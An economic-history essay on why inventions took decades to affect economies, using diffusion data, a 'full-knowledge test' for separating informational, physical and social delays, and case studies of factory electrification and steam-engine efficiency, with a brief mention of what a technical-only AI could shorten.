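# Why inventions took decades to matter: missing knowledge, physical and social limits, and what AI could shorten

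## What an invention-to-impact lag is and how its causes are sorted

An invention-to-impact lag is the time from the first working version of a technology to a measurable effect on output, costs or health across an economy. It has lasted decades for most of the major technologies of the past two centuries. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, and according to a short history in the newsletter Roots of Progress (2024), farmers were still plowing with horses two hundred years later. Economists call the later part of this delay diffusion, the spread of a technology among the people and firms who could use it. Diffusion may not start until years after the first working version, when the technology becomes worth adopting.

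Some of the delay between an invention and its impact comes from missing knowledge, because nobody has yet found a better design, a cheaper way to make it or a profitable use for it. Some of the delay would remain even with that knowledge, because factories take years to build, old machines keep running until they wear out, and institutions change slowly. Faster research can shorten only the delay caused by missing knowledge, so it matters how large that share has been.

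### Where the clock starts and stops

The length of an invention-to-impact lag depends on the dates chosen for its start and end. Solar electricity shows how much the starting date matters. Experimenters established the photovoltaic effect, in which light produces an electric current, in selenium in the late 1870s, and Bell Laboratories made a practical silicon cell in 1954. *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) uses Germany as the early market for solar power on the grid and dates the first commercial supply there to 1991. By 2009 Germany had a fifth of the solar capacity it had when the study's data were collected. If 2009 is the end date, the lag is about 130 years from the selenium experiments, 55 years from the silicon cell and 18 years from the first commercial supply.

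The definition above measures the lag from the working cell. Counting from the 1870s, when there was a principle but no product to adopt, would mix the slow growth of physics with the slow spread of a product. Counting from the first sale would leave out the 37 years in which engineers and buyers had a cell that worked but was not yet good or cheap enough for the grid.

The end date is harder to fix. Gross and colleagues list definitions of "widespread" use that range from 1% of the market to 50%. A little algebra gives a sense of how much this matters. Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, and the usual formula for it is the logistic,

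$$Y(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-r(t-t_0)}}$$

where $Y$ is the share of eventual users who have adopted by time $t$, $t_0$ is the date when half of them have, and $r$ sets the speed. Solving for time, the climb from 20% to 50% takes $\ln 4 / r$, or about $1.39/r$, while the climb from 10% to 90% takes $\ln 81 / r$, about $4.39/r$. So a technology that needs thirty years to go from 10% to 90% will pass from a fifth of its users to half of them in nine or ten years. Moving the finishing line that far adds a decade to the lag without changing anything about the technology.

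Productivity gains come later still, and steam is the classic case. Factories came to use engines widely more than fifty years after Newcomen, and steamships and locomotives arrived after about a hundred. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam's productivity gains came only after 1830. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) cites this result as a warning for forecasts about newer technologies. The gains came late mostly because the industries that first used steam were a small fraction of the economy. An industry's contribution to national productivity growth is roughly its own productivity growth times its share of output. If an industry with 2% of output doubles its productivity in ten years (about 7% a year), national productivity growth rises by about 0.14 percentage points a year, which is easy to miss. A technology can therefore transform its first users long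 before it has an impact in the sense used here.

### How long lags have been

Gross and colleagues, a group at Imperial College London, collected histories of 13 products for which they could date three events: the first laboratory prototype, the first commercial sale, and the year in which the number in use (or the installed capacity, for power stations) reached a fifth of its peak. Despite the paper's title, the sample includes the video recorder and the cash card. The median time from prototype to a fifth of peak was 32 years. Eight of the histories look like this:

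| Technology and market | Prototype | First commercial sale or supply | A fifth of peak use | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCD television, world | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 20 |
| Video recorder, UK | 1956 | 1975 | 1983 | 27 |
| Mobile phone, US | 1970 | 1983 | 1999 | 29 |
| Nuclear power, France | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 39 |
| Wind power, Denmark | 1957 | 1979 | 1997 | 40 |
| Combined-cycle gas turbine, UK | 1949 | 1990 | 1995 | 46 |
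| Solar power, Germany | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 55 |
| Car, US | 1885 | 1908 | 1954 | 69 |

The car's 69-year lag surprised Gross and colleagues, but it should be interpreted with care. Americans had 258 million household vehicles in 2014, the highest count in the data, and about a fifth of that, 53 million, in 1954. Cars were already common by then, but the fleet kept growing for another sixty years because the population and its incomes grew, which moved the one-fifth mark to a later date. For products whose sales were still rising, Gross and colleagues had to use the latest count as the peak, so those lags may be too short. The sample also contains only successes with good records.

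Power technologies took longer than consumer products, with a median of 43 years compared with 27. Gross and colleagues suggest that the long life of power stations and the time needed to scale up large units may explain some of the difference. They rightly don't draw a firm conclusion, because the two groups contain only four and nine technologies.

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, measured something different: how long after its invention a technology arrived in each country. Across 15 technologies and 166 countries, the average was 45 years. For most countries there is no record of an arrival date to look up, so the two economists inferred it from the shape of later use. Leaving out the terms for national income, their equation is

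$$y = a + bt + c\,\ln(t - \tau - D)$$

Here $y$ is the logarithm of use (tons of shipping, say, or number of telephones), $\tau$ is the year of invention and $D$ is the lag to be estimated. The growth rate of use is then $b + c/(t-\tau-D)$. The second term is $c/5$ five years after the technology arrives in a country and $c/50$ after fifty years, so a country where growth in use is still slowing quickly must have started using the technology recently.

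An earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008), uses steam and motor merchant ships as an example. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788. The curves imply that the United States adopted these ships in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

The method is ingenious but somewhat fragile. In the draft, 394 of the 1,278 country-technology pairs with enough data produced impossible estimates, which put adoption more than ten years before invention. Comin and Hobijn dropped these and a few dozen imprecise estimates, leaving 836. They had no similar rule for excluding implausibly late estimates, so the average lag may be too high. Very long lags also pull up the average, which was 47 years in the draft, compared with a median of 35. A more reliable result is that differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation in lags, while differences between countries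 accounted for 18%. This is a good reason to look for causes one technology at a time.

Lags have also become shorter. In the 2008 draft, technologies invented ten years later reached countries 4.3 years sooner after invention on average, and the trend was almost the same before and after 1950. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the exercise to 31 technologies and 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years, ranging from 119 years for steam and motor ships to 2 years for 4G mobile networks. That range exaggerates the speed-up. They count the lag for 4G from its commercial launch in Norway in 2009, after all the development work, but count the 56-year lag for solar power from the 1954 laboratory cell. Also, because the data stop in 2023, they cannot show a lag of more than 14 years for a technology launched in 2009, and any country slower than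 that is missing from them.

A technology can also arrive in a country without yet having much impact. Comin and Mestieri (2018) found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* that the gap in arrival dates between rich and poor countries had narrowed, while the gap in how intensively they used the technologies had widened. Changes to whole systems also take longer than the spread of single products. In *Historical energy transitions*, the fastest switch within one sector took thirty years, and switches across an entire economy took much longer. The roboticist Rodney Brooks estimates in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that reshaping an economy takes more than fifty years of continuous deployment at scale, though he is generalizing from examples rather than from a data set.

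In a leading country, then, a working device can reasonably be expected to take two to five decades to come into wide use, and it may take even longer to affect national productivity.

### Three kinds of cause and a test for sorting them

A delay has an informational cause when nobody has found a design, method or use, or when the finding has not reached the people who need it. It has a physical cause when it depends on how fast equipment wears out, people can build factories and networks, or materials and organisms respond. It has a social cause when it depends on rules, approval procedures, trust, skills or the way people organize work.

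Most real lags have more than one kind of cause, as the slow electrification of factories did. The lag for the combined-cycle gas turbine, a power plant that uses the hot exhaust of a gas turbine to raise steam for a second turbine, is unusually easy to divide by cause. Engineers had the idea working in 1949, and manufacturers sold the first large units in 1970, to Japan and France. From 1975 to 1990 a European rule restricted burning gas for electricity. Britain commissioned its first commercial plant in 1990 and passed the one-fifth mark five years later, helped by the liberalization of its electricity market. Roughly, the first two decades look informational and the fifteen years under the rule look social, while the last five years went into building plants.

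Few histories have such clean dates. For the rest, it helps to imagine how long adoption would still have taken if people had known at the start everything they knew at the end. This thought experiment can be called the full-knowledge test. If $T$ is the actual lag and $F$ is the lag in the imagined case, the informational part of the delay is $T - F$, and $F$ is what physical and social causes would have imposed anyway. The test assumes only extra knowledge, not extra machines, trained workers or permits.

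Suppose a workshop builds an electric kiln that fires bricks with half the energy of the old kind. The kiln works, but its lining cracks, and engineers need six years to find one that lasts. They need four more to find a cheap way of making the heating elements. Fire-safety officials then take two years to approve the design. Brickworks buy a new kiln only when an old one wears out. Kilns last twenty years and their ages are evenly spread, so 5% are replaced each year. Ten years after approval, half the country's kilns are electric and the industry's fuel bill has visibly dropped. The lag from invention to impact is 22 years. Missing knowledge accounts for ten of those years, social delay for two and physical delay for ten. If the workshop had known how to make the lining and the elements from the first day, approval and replacement would still have taken 12 years.

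The subtraction can mislead when delays overlap. Suppose the officials had begun their tests two years earlier, while the engineers were still working on the elements. The lag would then have been 20 years, and full knowledge would have saved only eight of them, even though the engineers worked for ten. The saving depends on the critical path, the chain of steps that determines when a project ends.

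The test also measures only the delay caused by learning late what people knew by the end, so it misses time that undiscovered ideas could have saved. For example, a cheap kit for converting old kilns may have been possible all along, though nobody thought of it. Such a kit would have shortened the ten years of replacement, but the test leaves those years unchanged.

### Where the sorting is hard

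Knowledge may exist but not yet have reached the people who could use it. In a 2000 survey that Gross and colleagues draw on, the economist Paul Geroski contrasted two families of models that explain why adoption is gradual. In "epidemic" models, news of the technology takes time to spread from users to non-users. In "probit" models, everyone may have heard of the technology, but potential adopters differ, and it does not yet suit them all.

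The epidemic idea has a simple mathematical form, which David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, traces to Edwin Mansfield's work of 1961. If $P$ is the share of people who have adopted and people meet at random, a meeting between a user and a non-user has a probability proportional to $P(1-P)$, so

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = nP(1-P)$$

with $n$ standing for how readily the newly informed convert. Growth is slow at first because there are few users to pass on the news, and slow at the end because there are few people left to hear it. The solution is the logistic curve again.

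David's own work on the mechanical reaper belongs to the other family. He deliberately assumed that Midwestern farmers before the Civil War had full information and wanted to maximize profit, and still got slow adoption. In simplified form, if a reaper costs $c$ a year to own and saves $L$ days of labor per acre at a daily wage $w$, it is profitable only on farms with more than $c/(wL)$ acres of grain. Farmers with large farms buy first, and those below the threshold are right not to buy until the reaper becomes cheap enough relative to labor.

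Under the full-knowledge test, the delay disappears if slow news caused it, but most of it remains if the threshold did. Full knowledge would still remove part of the reaper's delay, because Cyrus McCormick's reaper of 1834 needed a significant improvement, patented in 1845, and that knowledge was missing. Both accounts can produce the same S-shaped curve, and David calls most of the rival models "observationally equivalent" at the level where economists usually fit them. Detailed data on the early years can sometimes separate them, because adoption speeds up differently under each mechanism. Otherwise one has to find out what the non-adopters knew and whether buying would have been profitable.

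Every kind of cause contributed to the lag for hybrid corn, the best-known case in this literature. Zvi Griliches showed in 1957 that its share of American corn acreage rose along an S-curve in state after state. Seed companies had to breed separate varieties for local soils, climates and pests, so in some states the right seed did not exist for years, and once it did, farmers had to hear about it. David adds that a well-informed farmer might still refuse to plant it, since the new plants needed fertilizer, more water and weed control, and a failed harvest could leave the family without cash for the next year's seed.

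Some knowledge can be gained only by producing or using the invention. Von Hippel and Tyre (1995), in *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, studied factory machines that had worked very well in the development laboratory but promptly failed in use. The full-knowledge test classes such a delay as informational, which is right in the sense that an engineer who knew of the fault beforehand could have designed it out. But people may not have been able to know of it until the machine had run for some months on a factory floor. Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, likewise describes how use in new settings leads to improvements in the original invention. The test establishes only whether having the missing knowledge would have saved time. It is also necessary to establish whether anyone could have had that knowledge sooner without building and running the equipment.

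Price causes trouble of another kind. New products are nearly always expensive, and it is tempting to put this down to missing knowledge. Write the cost of one unit as

$$\text{unit cost} = \frac{K}{Q} + v$$

where $K$ is the yearly cost of the plant, $Q$ is the number of units it makes and $v$ is the labor and material in each one. A plant that costs \$100 million a year adds \$10,000 to the price of each unit if it makes ten thousand of them, and \$100 if it makes a million. Better methods lower $v$, and sometimes $K$ as well, and full knowledge would bring those savings at once. Spreading $K$ over more units takes more customers, and they may be waiting for the price to fall.

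These effects can rarely be separated in historical price records, because methods improved and factories grew in the same years. A manufacturer who knew that a million people would buy might build the large plant straight away, so some of what looks like a physical limit of scale is ignorance about demand. In other cases, buyers' incomes are too low. Gross and colleagues give this as one reason for the car's long rise, since a car cost far more relative to income than any other consumer product in their sample.

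These distinctions matter for proposals to build a science-and-engineering-only AI, which would be trained and used only on technical problems and designed not to model people or itself. Such a system could address informational causes, especially where finding the answer does not require running a factory first, but it could not make a kiln wear out faster or persuade a fire-safety official. The larger the informational share of past lags, the more of AI's potential economic benefit such a system could deliver.

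## Redesigning the factory around the electric motor, 1883 to 1929

American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. Economists have often cited this gap of about forty years as a precedent for the slow gains from computers. It is also a good first case for the full-knowledge test, because the records allow a rough estimate of how much of the delay came from missing knowledge. Engineers argued about electric drive in print as they learned about it, and the horsepower of the engines and motors in use was recorded every ten years.

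### From one engine to a motor on every machine

Before electricity, a single steam engine or waterwheel usually ran a whole factory. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the system. The engine turned line shafts, iron or steel rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter parallel rods called countershafts, and more belts carried it down to the machines. To start a machine, the operator worked a clutch or pulled a lever that moved its belt from an idle pulley to a driving one.

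All the shafts turned from morning to night, even when few machines were working. Estimates of the power lost in turning them range from a third to three-quarters of the engine's output. If a line shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped. Above all, the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order in which the work was done.

The first electric factories kept nearly all of this. In electric line shaft drive, a motor replaced the engine and turned the same shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms and another drove 500. Electricity appealed mainly because wires could bring cheap water power from a dam some distance away.

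Small workshops had a different reason to switch to electricity. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* reports that in 1891 small steam engines burned seven to ten pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while the largest burned as little as a pound and a half. A shop that needed five horsepower could buy it as electricity for about the daily wage of the man who would otherwise have tended its engine and boiler. A large mill with an efficient engine would not have saved as much by switching.

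In 1891 the mechanical engineer H. C. Spaulding proposed group drive, in which each group of machines would have a short line shaft with its own motor. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, was probably the first large plant to run this way, with 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet each. A foreman could stop the shafts in one shop while the others kept working. The shops could also stand at any angle to each other. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with shops in six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very awkward to drive from a single shaft.

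Unit drive gives every machine its own motor and does away with the shafts, but it needs far more motor capacity. Suppose ten lathes each draw five horsepower at full load but only 0.8 on average, or eight for the whole group. The lathes rarely all peak together, so with group drive one ten-horsepower motor can run them all with some margin. Unit drive takes ten five-horsepower motors, fifty horsepower in all. In practice, Devine reports, unit drive often took five to seven times the capacity of group drive. Owners saved on belts, oiling and heavy roofs, but unit drive usually still cost somewhat more to install.

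### Why the gains came from layout

Cheaper power could not have justified rebuilding a factory. Fuel or purchased electricity made up 0.5% to 3% of a product's cost, and the full cost of driving machinery, including equipment and upkeep, was probably closer to 5% than to 10%. Group drive typically saved 20% to 25% of the coal. Where fuel was 3% of a product's cost, a 25% saving lowered the total by only 0.75%.

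Higher output was worth much more than the saving on coal. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized reports from manufacturers who had switched to electric driving. Output had often risen by 20% or 30%, sometimes more, "with the same floor space, machinery, and number of workmen." If materials make up half of a factory's costs, and wages, buildings and machines the other half, then making 25% more goods with the same workers and equipment cuts that second half by a fifth per unit. The total cost per unit falls by 10%, which is more than ten times the saving on coal.

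Most of the extra output came from moving materials better. Without shafts, manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so parts no longer traveled back and forth across the floor. The economist Harry Jerome estimated in 1934 that handling took over 20% of the average factory's wage bill, so shorter trips saved money. Removing the belts and shafts also made room for overhead cranes, which they had kept out of most of the factory. One speaker at the 1895 meeting of the American Institute of Electrical Engineers observed that workers often spent more time loading and unloading heavy pieces than the machines spent cutting them.

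Electric drive also brought smaller gains. Belts slip under load, so a machine with its own motor ran at a steadier speed. Workers could carry portable power tools to a large workpiece instead of hauling the workpiece to a machine. The Government Printing Office fitted in forty more presses without enlarging its building. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as belts and shafts.

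These accounts came from manufacturers and equipment sellers who chose to speak at engineering meetings, and those with disappointing results had less reason to speak. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) provides a better check. It uses North Carolina state labor reports on 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926, and follows the same mills over time so that a mill's lasting advantages are not mistaken for an effect of electricity. Mills that electrified increased their output and productivity relative to those that did not.

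Damron also found that electrified factories did not start making better products or running night shifts, which rules out two other explanations for their rise in output per worker. Their additional capital and energy explained relatively little of the rise. Reorganization is a likely source of the rest, but the evidence for it is indirect. The state asked mills what kind of power they used, so its data do not distinguish a mill with one motor in the basement from a mill with a motor on every loom.

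### When engineers learned each part

Devine dates what engineers knew by quoting what they said at the time. Group drive began with Spaulding's proposal in 1891. Engineers debated unit drive at their societies' meetings from 1895 to 1904. Through the 1890s most advised against it except for the largest machines, because it required more motor capacity, but by 1904 most expected it to take over for nearly all large tools. Crocker summarized the output gains midway through this debate.

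The table shows this progress alongside the horsepower figures from Devine's longer report. "Direct drive" means engines and waterwheels that turned machinery through shafts, without electricity.

| Year | Direct drive (million hp) | Electric motors (million hp) | Electric share | What engineers had worked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 5.8 | 0.02 | under 1% | Reliable small motors that could turn a line shaft |
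| 1899 | 9.4 | 0.5 | just under 5% | Group drive; unit drive still under debate |
| 1909 | 14.0 | 4.6 | 25% | The output gains from unit drive; the first lathes adapted to it |
| 1919 | 13.8 | 15.6 | 53% | Cheap generation in large steam turbines |
| 1929 | 9.3 | 33.8 | 78% | Unit drive as the usual choice; machine tools only partly redesigned |

The last two shares overstate how much of the work motors did, because a factory that changed from group to unit drive might install five times the horsepower to run the same machines. If electric drive in 1929 had on average twice the capacity of direct drive for the same work, its share of the work would have been about 65% rather than 78%.

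By about 1901, a manufacturer who read the engineering journals could have known most of the argument for unit drive. Motors then supplied little more than 5% of factory power, and they took almost two more decades to reach half. One reason is that factories needed to know more than the argument for unit drive. Unit drive also depended on complementary inventions, meaning other inventions without which it was of little use.

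Machine tools were the most important of these. Toolmakers had always built lathes and drills with pulleys for a belt, and in 1901 few machines could take a motor directly. Some machines worked only slightly better with a motor. Better steel then led toolmakers to change their designs, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30% of their models to motors. The engineer F. B. Duncan thought this was not enough and called for "a complete re-design of present machine tools." Progress was slow, and a textbook published in 1928 describes only a trend toward building the motor into the machine.

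Nikola Tesla invented the alternating-current induction motor in 1888, and Westinghouse began selling it four years later. It was cheaper, lighter and simpler than a direct-current motor, and it did not throw sparks, which could ignite the lint in cotton mills. But nobody had a practical way to vary its speed, and a general-purpose lathe needs many speeds. This mattered less in the first decade of the twentieth century, as manufacturers bought more specialized machines that each ran at a narrow range of speeds. Devine could not tell whether the spread of these motors caused the specialization or resulted from it.

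Engineers in the 1920s still did not fully agree on where unit drive was worth its cost. F. H. Penney of General Electric wrote in 1926 that it was hard to choose between group and unit drive without knowing all of a plant's operating conditions, though he thought unit drive predominated in new installations. Salesmen helped spread this know-how. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering and installation for free, because a motor in the wrong arrangement might not raise output.

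Some of this knowledge came only from use. An engineer at the motor company Crocker-Wheeler recalled that factories bought electric drive because salesmen promised it would cut their coal bills by 20% to 60%, then found other savings that nobody had promised. A clever engineer in 1885 could perhaps have worked out the benefits of clear headroom from a drawing, but would have found it much harder to predict how steadier speeds would affect a particular loom.

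### Whether old factories explain the wait

The best-known explanation of the delay is mostly physical. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that manufacturers were slow to electrify because replacing factories that still worked was unprofitable. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) repeats this argument and adds others.

An owner who has already paid for a steam mill may be right to keep it even if an electric mill would cost less to run. Suppose the steam mill costs \$90,000 a year to run. An electric mill of the same size would cost \$100,000 a year, made up of \$75,000 to run it and \$25,000 to pay for the building and machines, so the owner should keep the steam mill. Someone without a mill would have to pay for a building and machines either way. If those also cost \$25,000 a year for a steam mill, its total would be \$115,000,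 and the newcomer should build the electric one. The money already spent on old mills therefore explains why their owners kept the shafts, but not why anyone would install shafts in a new mill.

Devine reproduces an index of the capital in American manufacturing, set at 100 in 1879, that rose from 385.5 in 1899 to 1,222.4 in 1919. Even if every building and machine from 1899 had survived with no loss of value, they would have made up only 32% of the 1919 total. At least two-thirds of the capital in 1919 was therefore less than twenty years old. Manufacturers had bought it after group drive was in use and while engineers were publishing the case for unit drive, yet 47% of factory power in 1919 still came from direct drive.

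The horsepower figures also show, without any need to value capital, that old plant alone cannot explain the wait for electric drive, because manufacturers were still adding shafts. Between 1899 and 1909, direct drive grew by 4.6 million horsepower, most of it in steam engines, and electric drive grew by 4.1 million. More than half of the net growth in factory power therefore went into the old system. Direct drive rose from 9.4 million horsepower in 1899 to 13.8 million in 1919, so at least 4.4 million of the 1919 total, nearly a third, was new since 1899.

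David's explanation fits the later years better. Direct drive stopped growing after 1909 and stayed almost level until 1919, as one would expect if owners bought motors for new capacity and kept their old engines running. They got rid of a third of their direct drive only in the 1920s.

The capital index also has limits that favor David's argument. It measures the value of capital rather than physical plant, and it includes inventories. It subtracts depreciation, although a mill that has lost most of its value on paper may still run at full capacity. Most importantly, it doesn't show where the new capital went. A manufacturer who added a wing to an old mill, or bought fifty new looms and belted them to the existing line shaft, was adding capital that depended on an old layout. If half of the capital added between 1899 and 1919 went into such extensions, up to two-thirds of the 1919 stock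 was either old or dependent on an old layout. David and Wright similarly say that mixing old and new equipment often limited what a factory could do with electricity.

Damron found signs of the same effect in individual factories. Those that used steam were more likely to electrify than those that used water power, which he attributes to what owners had already invested in water power. That is plausible, but a mill on a river also had no coal bill to cut, so it had less to gain from switching. He also found that factories owned by corporations were more likely to electrify than those owned by individuals or partnerships, and suggests that small owners could not raise the money.

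### Cheap power, expensive labor and the 1920s

The supply of electricity explains some of the new steam engines of 1899 to 1909, which old plant does not explain. In 1909 manufacturers generated the power for 64% of their motor capacity themselves. Choosing motors therefore often meant building a small power station, and a firm that had to buy a steam engine anyway might reasonably connect it to a shaft rather than a generator. By 1919 utilities supplied 57% of the motor capacity. They made electricity available for the first time to small manufacturers, who had often rented floor space along with power from someone else's shaft.

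Damron found that North Carolina factories near a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify, but only if they were within about 30 kilometers of it. Manufacturers farther away had to wait for someone to build power lines.

David and Wright put the turning point between 1914 and 1917, when the price of utility power fell substantially in real terms. Missing knowledge, physical limits and social limits had all delayed this fall. Generating power cheaply on a large scale required the steam turbine, which arrived in central power stations around 1900 and became the main source of their power around 1917. Utilities also had to build the stations and connect them over wide areas. They needed political changes that freed them from regulation by individual towns, and holding companies through which investors could finance regional networks.

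Labor became more expensive at about the same time. Before 1914, more than a million European immigrants a year had arrived in the United States. The war interrupted this, and Congress then restricted immigration. After 1920, hourly industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to general prices than they had been ten years earlier. As with the reaper, higher wages meant that a machine could save less labor and still be worth its cost. With wages 60% higher, a factory needs to save only about 63% as many hours of handling (1/1.6) to justify the additional cost of unit drive. Some manufacturers who kept their shafts in 1905 may have understood unit drive well and correctly decided that labor was too cheap to justify it, in which case knowing more would not have changed their decision.

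Finally, David and Wright add that the favorable investment climate of the 1920s gave firms the opportunity to build fully electric plants. But opportunity alone was not enough, because manufacturers had a much larger one before 1919. The capital index rose by only 8% between 1919 and 1929, after rising by 71% in the previous decade. The investment of the 1920s must have gone mostly into replacing and rearranging what factories already had, and the new layouts needed less capital for a given output. Manufacturing output rose by 64% in the decade while hours of work fell by 5%.

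Total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labor and capital, grew by less than 1% a year in manufacturing for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Electrification was probably not the only cause. Damron cites studies that attribute between a quarter and a half of the decade's TFP growth in manufacturing to electrification, and David and Wright give part of the credit to changes in hiring and management that followed the rise in wages.

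Most of the wait also seems to have come before factories adopted electricity. *Powering Up Productivity*, a study by Fiszbein and colleagues, compares industries across American counties from 1890 to 1940, using each industry's energy needs and each county's distance from early hydroelectric plants. It finds that gains in labor productivity from electricity came quickly and lasted, contrary to the usual account that adopters struggled for years. If that is right, learning to use electricity inside each factory accounted for less of the delay than the time before manufacturers found it worthwhile to switch.

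### What full knowledge in 1885 would have changed

Frank Sprague introduced the first reliable and efficient motors of more than one horsepower in 1885, so that year is a reasonable starting point for the full-knowledge test. If American engineers had known then how to build induction motors, steam turbines, long-distance power lines and machine tools with their own motors, and how to lay out a factory around them, they would still have had to build factories to make the motors and turbines, and then the power stations.

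Suppose the preparations had taken until 1889, and all capital added after that had been electric while no older plant closed early. The capital index was 231.6 in 1889. Old plant would have dropped to 47% of the total when the index reached 231.6/0.47, or 493, which happened around 1903. Direct drive actually fell to 47% of factory power in 1919, so full knowledge would have saved about 16 years. If the preparations had taken until 1899, the same calculation gives about 1911, a saving of seven or eight years. Letting 2% of the old plant wear out each year adds three or four years to each saving. Full knowledge would therefore have saved roughly 7 to 20 of the 34 years between 1885 and 1919.

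Several things could move the true figure within that range or outside it. Where owners extended old mills, some new machinery would still have run on shafts, and low wages would have made unit drive less attractive before the war. On the other hand, manufacturers with full knowledge could have skipped line shafts and group drive, so the productivity gains would have arrived with the motors instead of after them.

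Countries that electrified later provide a partial check, because they could borrow what Americans had learned. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003), a later version of their essay, describes Japan and Britain. Japanese cotton spinners were using electric power by 1903 at the latest, and by 1930 the change to electricity was more complete in Japanese industry than in American industry. That took at least 27 years, up to 19 fewer than the 46 it took in the United States. The comparison probably overstates the value of borrowed knowledge, because Japan also had fewer steam-powered factories to replace and could import machines. Japanese spinners were also still acquiring knowledge, since they moved from group to unit drive at about the same time as Americans did. They waited partly because of cost. A 1923 study of Japanese mills found that unit drive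 cost 10% to 27% more to install than group drive. Unit drive spread more widely once domestic manufacturers produced more small motors.

In Britain, factory electrification depended more on the power supply. Parliament created the Central Electricity Board only in 1926, and engineers built most of the national grid between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, British factories had essentially caught up with American ones in their use of electric power. Many British manufacturers had to wait for the grid, even though they had always had access to American engineering journals.

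The final table applies the full-knowledge test to each cause. The figures for missing knowledge are upper limits, based mostly on how long after 1885 engineers acquired that knowledge. Engineers worked on these problems at the same time, so the figures overlap and do not add up to the total. For machine tools, the wait was longer than 20 years, but the time needed to build and replace plant limits the saving to about 20 years.

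| Cause of delay | Kind | When it eased | Years saved by full knowledge in 1885 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No designs for induction motors or large steam turbines | Informational | 1888 to 1900 | Up to 15 |
| Nobody had worked out group drive, unit drive and the layouts they allowed | Informational | 1891 to about 1901 | Up to 16 |
| Machine tools designed for belts | Informational at first, then physical | From 1904, still incomplete in 1928 | Up to 20 |
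| Too few power stations and lines | Physical | About 1914 to 1919 | None |
| Town-by-town regulation of utilities and limited finance | Social | 1910s and 1920s | None |
| Old factories, and extensions that relied on their shafts | Physical | Mostly the 1920s | Little or none |
| Labor too cheap to be worth saving | Social | After 1914 | None |
| All causes together | Mixed | 53% electric in 1919 | About 7 to 20 of 34 |

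## Improving a first version and finding uses for it

Many manufacturers who turned down electric motors in the 1890s made a sound decision, since few machine tools could use one yet. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg (1972) argued in *Factors affecting the diffusion of technology* that slow adoption is often a sensible response to a poor early version. Historians tend to date an invention from the first example that worked, but most people eventually bought a much better machine that engineers had spent decades improving. Adoption can look fairly quick if we count from the year the improved version first beat the alternative.

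Rosenberg's later essay *Uncertainty and Technological Change* uses the computer as one of its examples. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, was more than 100 feet long and needed 18,000 vacuum tubes to work at once. Around 1949 Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, rejected the idea that computers would have a large market. Rosenberg thinks Watson was not far wrong about machines like ENIAC, but Watson did not foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become.

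The older technology may improve as well. Builders of wooden sailing ships made some of their best advances between 1850 and 1880, just after iron-hulled steamships appeared. Their new ships were faster, carried more cargo for their size and needed only a third of the crew, so a shipowner who ordered another sailing ship in 1860 may have had good reason to.

### Coal consumption and the uses of steam

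Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines, and for a long time people thought of it only as a pump. It burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, which was tolerable at a coal mine, where fuel was cheap and nearby. The table gives later figures from *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003), along with the coal needed to supply one horsepower for a working year of 3,000 hours.

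| Engine | Coal per horsepower-hour (pounds) | Coal per horsepower for 3,000 hours (tons) | Main new uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen, from 1712 | 30 | 40 | Pumping mines |
| Watt, patented 1769 | 12.5 | 17 | Textile mills, ironworks |
| High pressure, common by the mid-19th century | 5 | 7 | Railways, steamships, many more mills |
| Very high pressure, early 20th century | 2 | 3 | Generating electricity |

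Fuel consumption mattered most at sea, because a ship has to carry its coal. Suppose a ship with a 1,000-horsepower engine can carry 2,000 tons and takes ten days to cross an ocean. At 30 pounds per horsepower-hour, it would need 3,200 tons of coal, more than it could carry. At 12.5 pounds, coal would take up two-thirds of its capacity, at 5 pounds about a quarter, and at 2 pounds about a tenth. This helps explain why steam and motor ships had the longest average lag in Fink and colleagues' data, 119 years. For railways, engine size mattered too, and high-pressure steam made it possible to build an engine small enough to move itself.

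Arthur Woolf pioneered efficient high-pressure engines in Cornwall early in the nineteenth century. Cornish tin mines paid high prices for coal, so they had good reason to save it. In Lancashire, where coal was cheap, such engines did not pay in textile mills until the invention of a better boiler in the early 1840s. For decades, most mill owners were right not to buy these engines, even though engineers knew they were much more efficient.

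American manufacturers seem to have switched to steam soon after it became worth buying. Steam became cheaper than water power in most American locations only in the 1850s. It supplied more horsepower than water by the 1860s, only about a decade after it became cheaper but about 150 years after Newcomen's engine.

Steam's productivity gains came late for the same reason. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004) found that they peaked about a hundred years after Watt's invention. The 2003 working paper gives the underlying figures. Costs are for a textile mill in a district with cheap coal, except the 1760 figure, which is for a mine pump.

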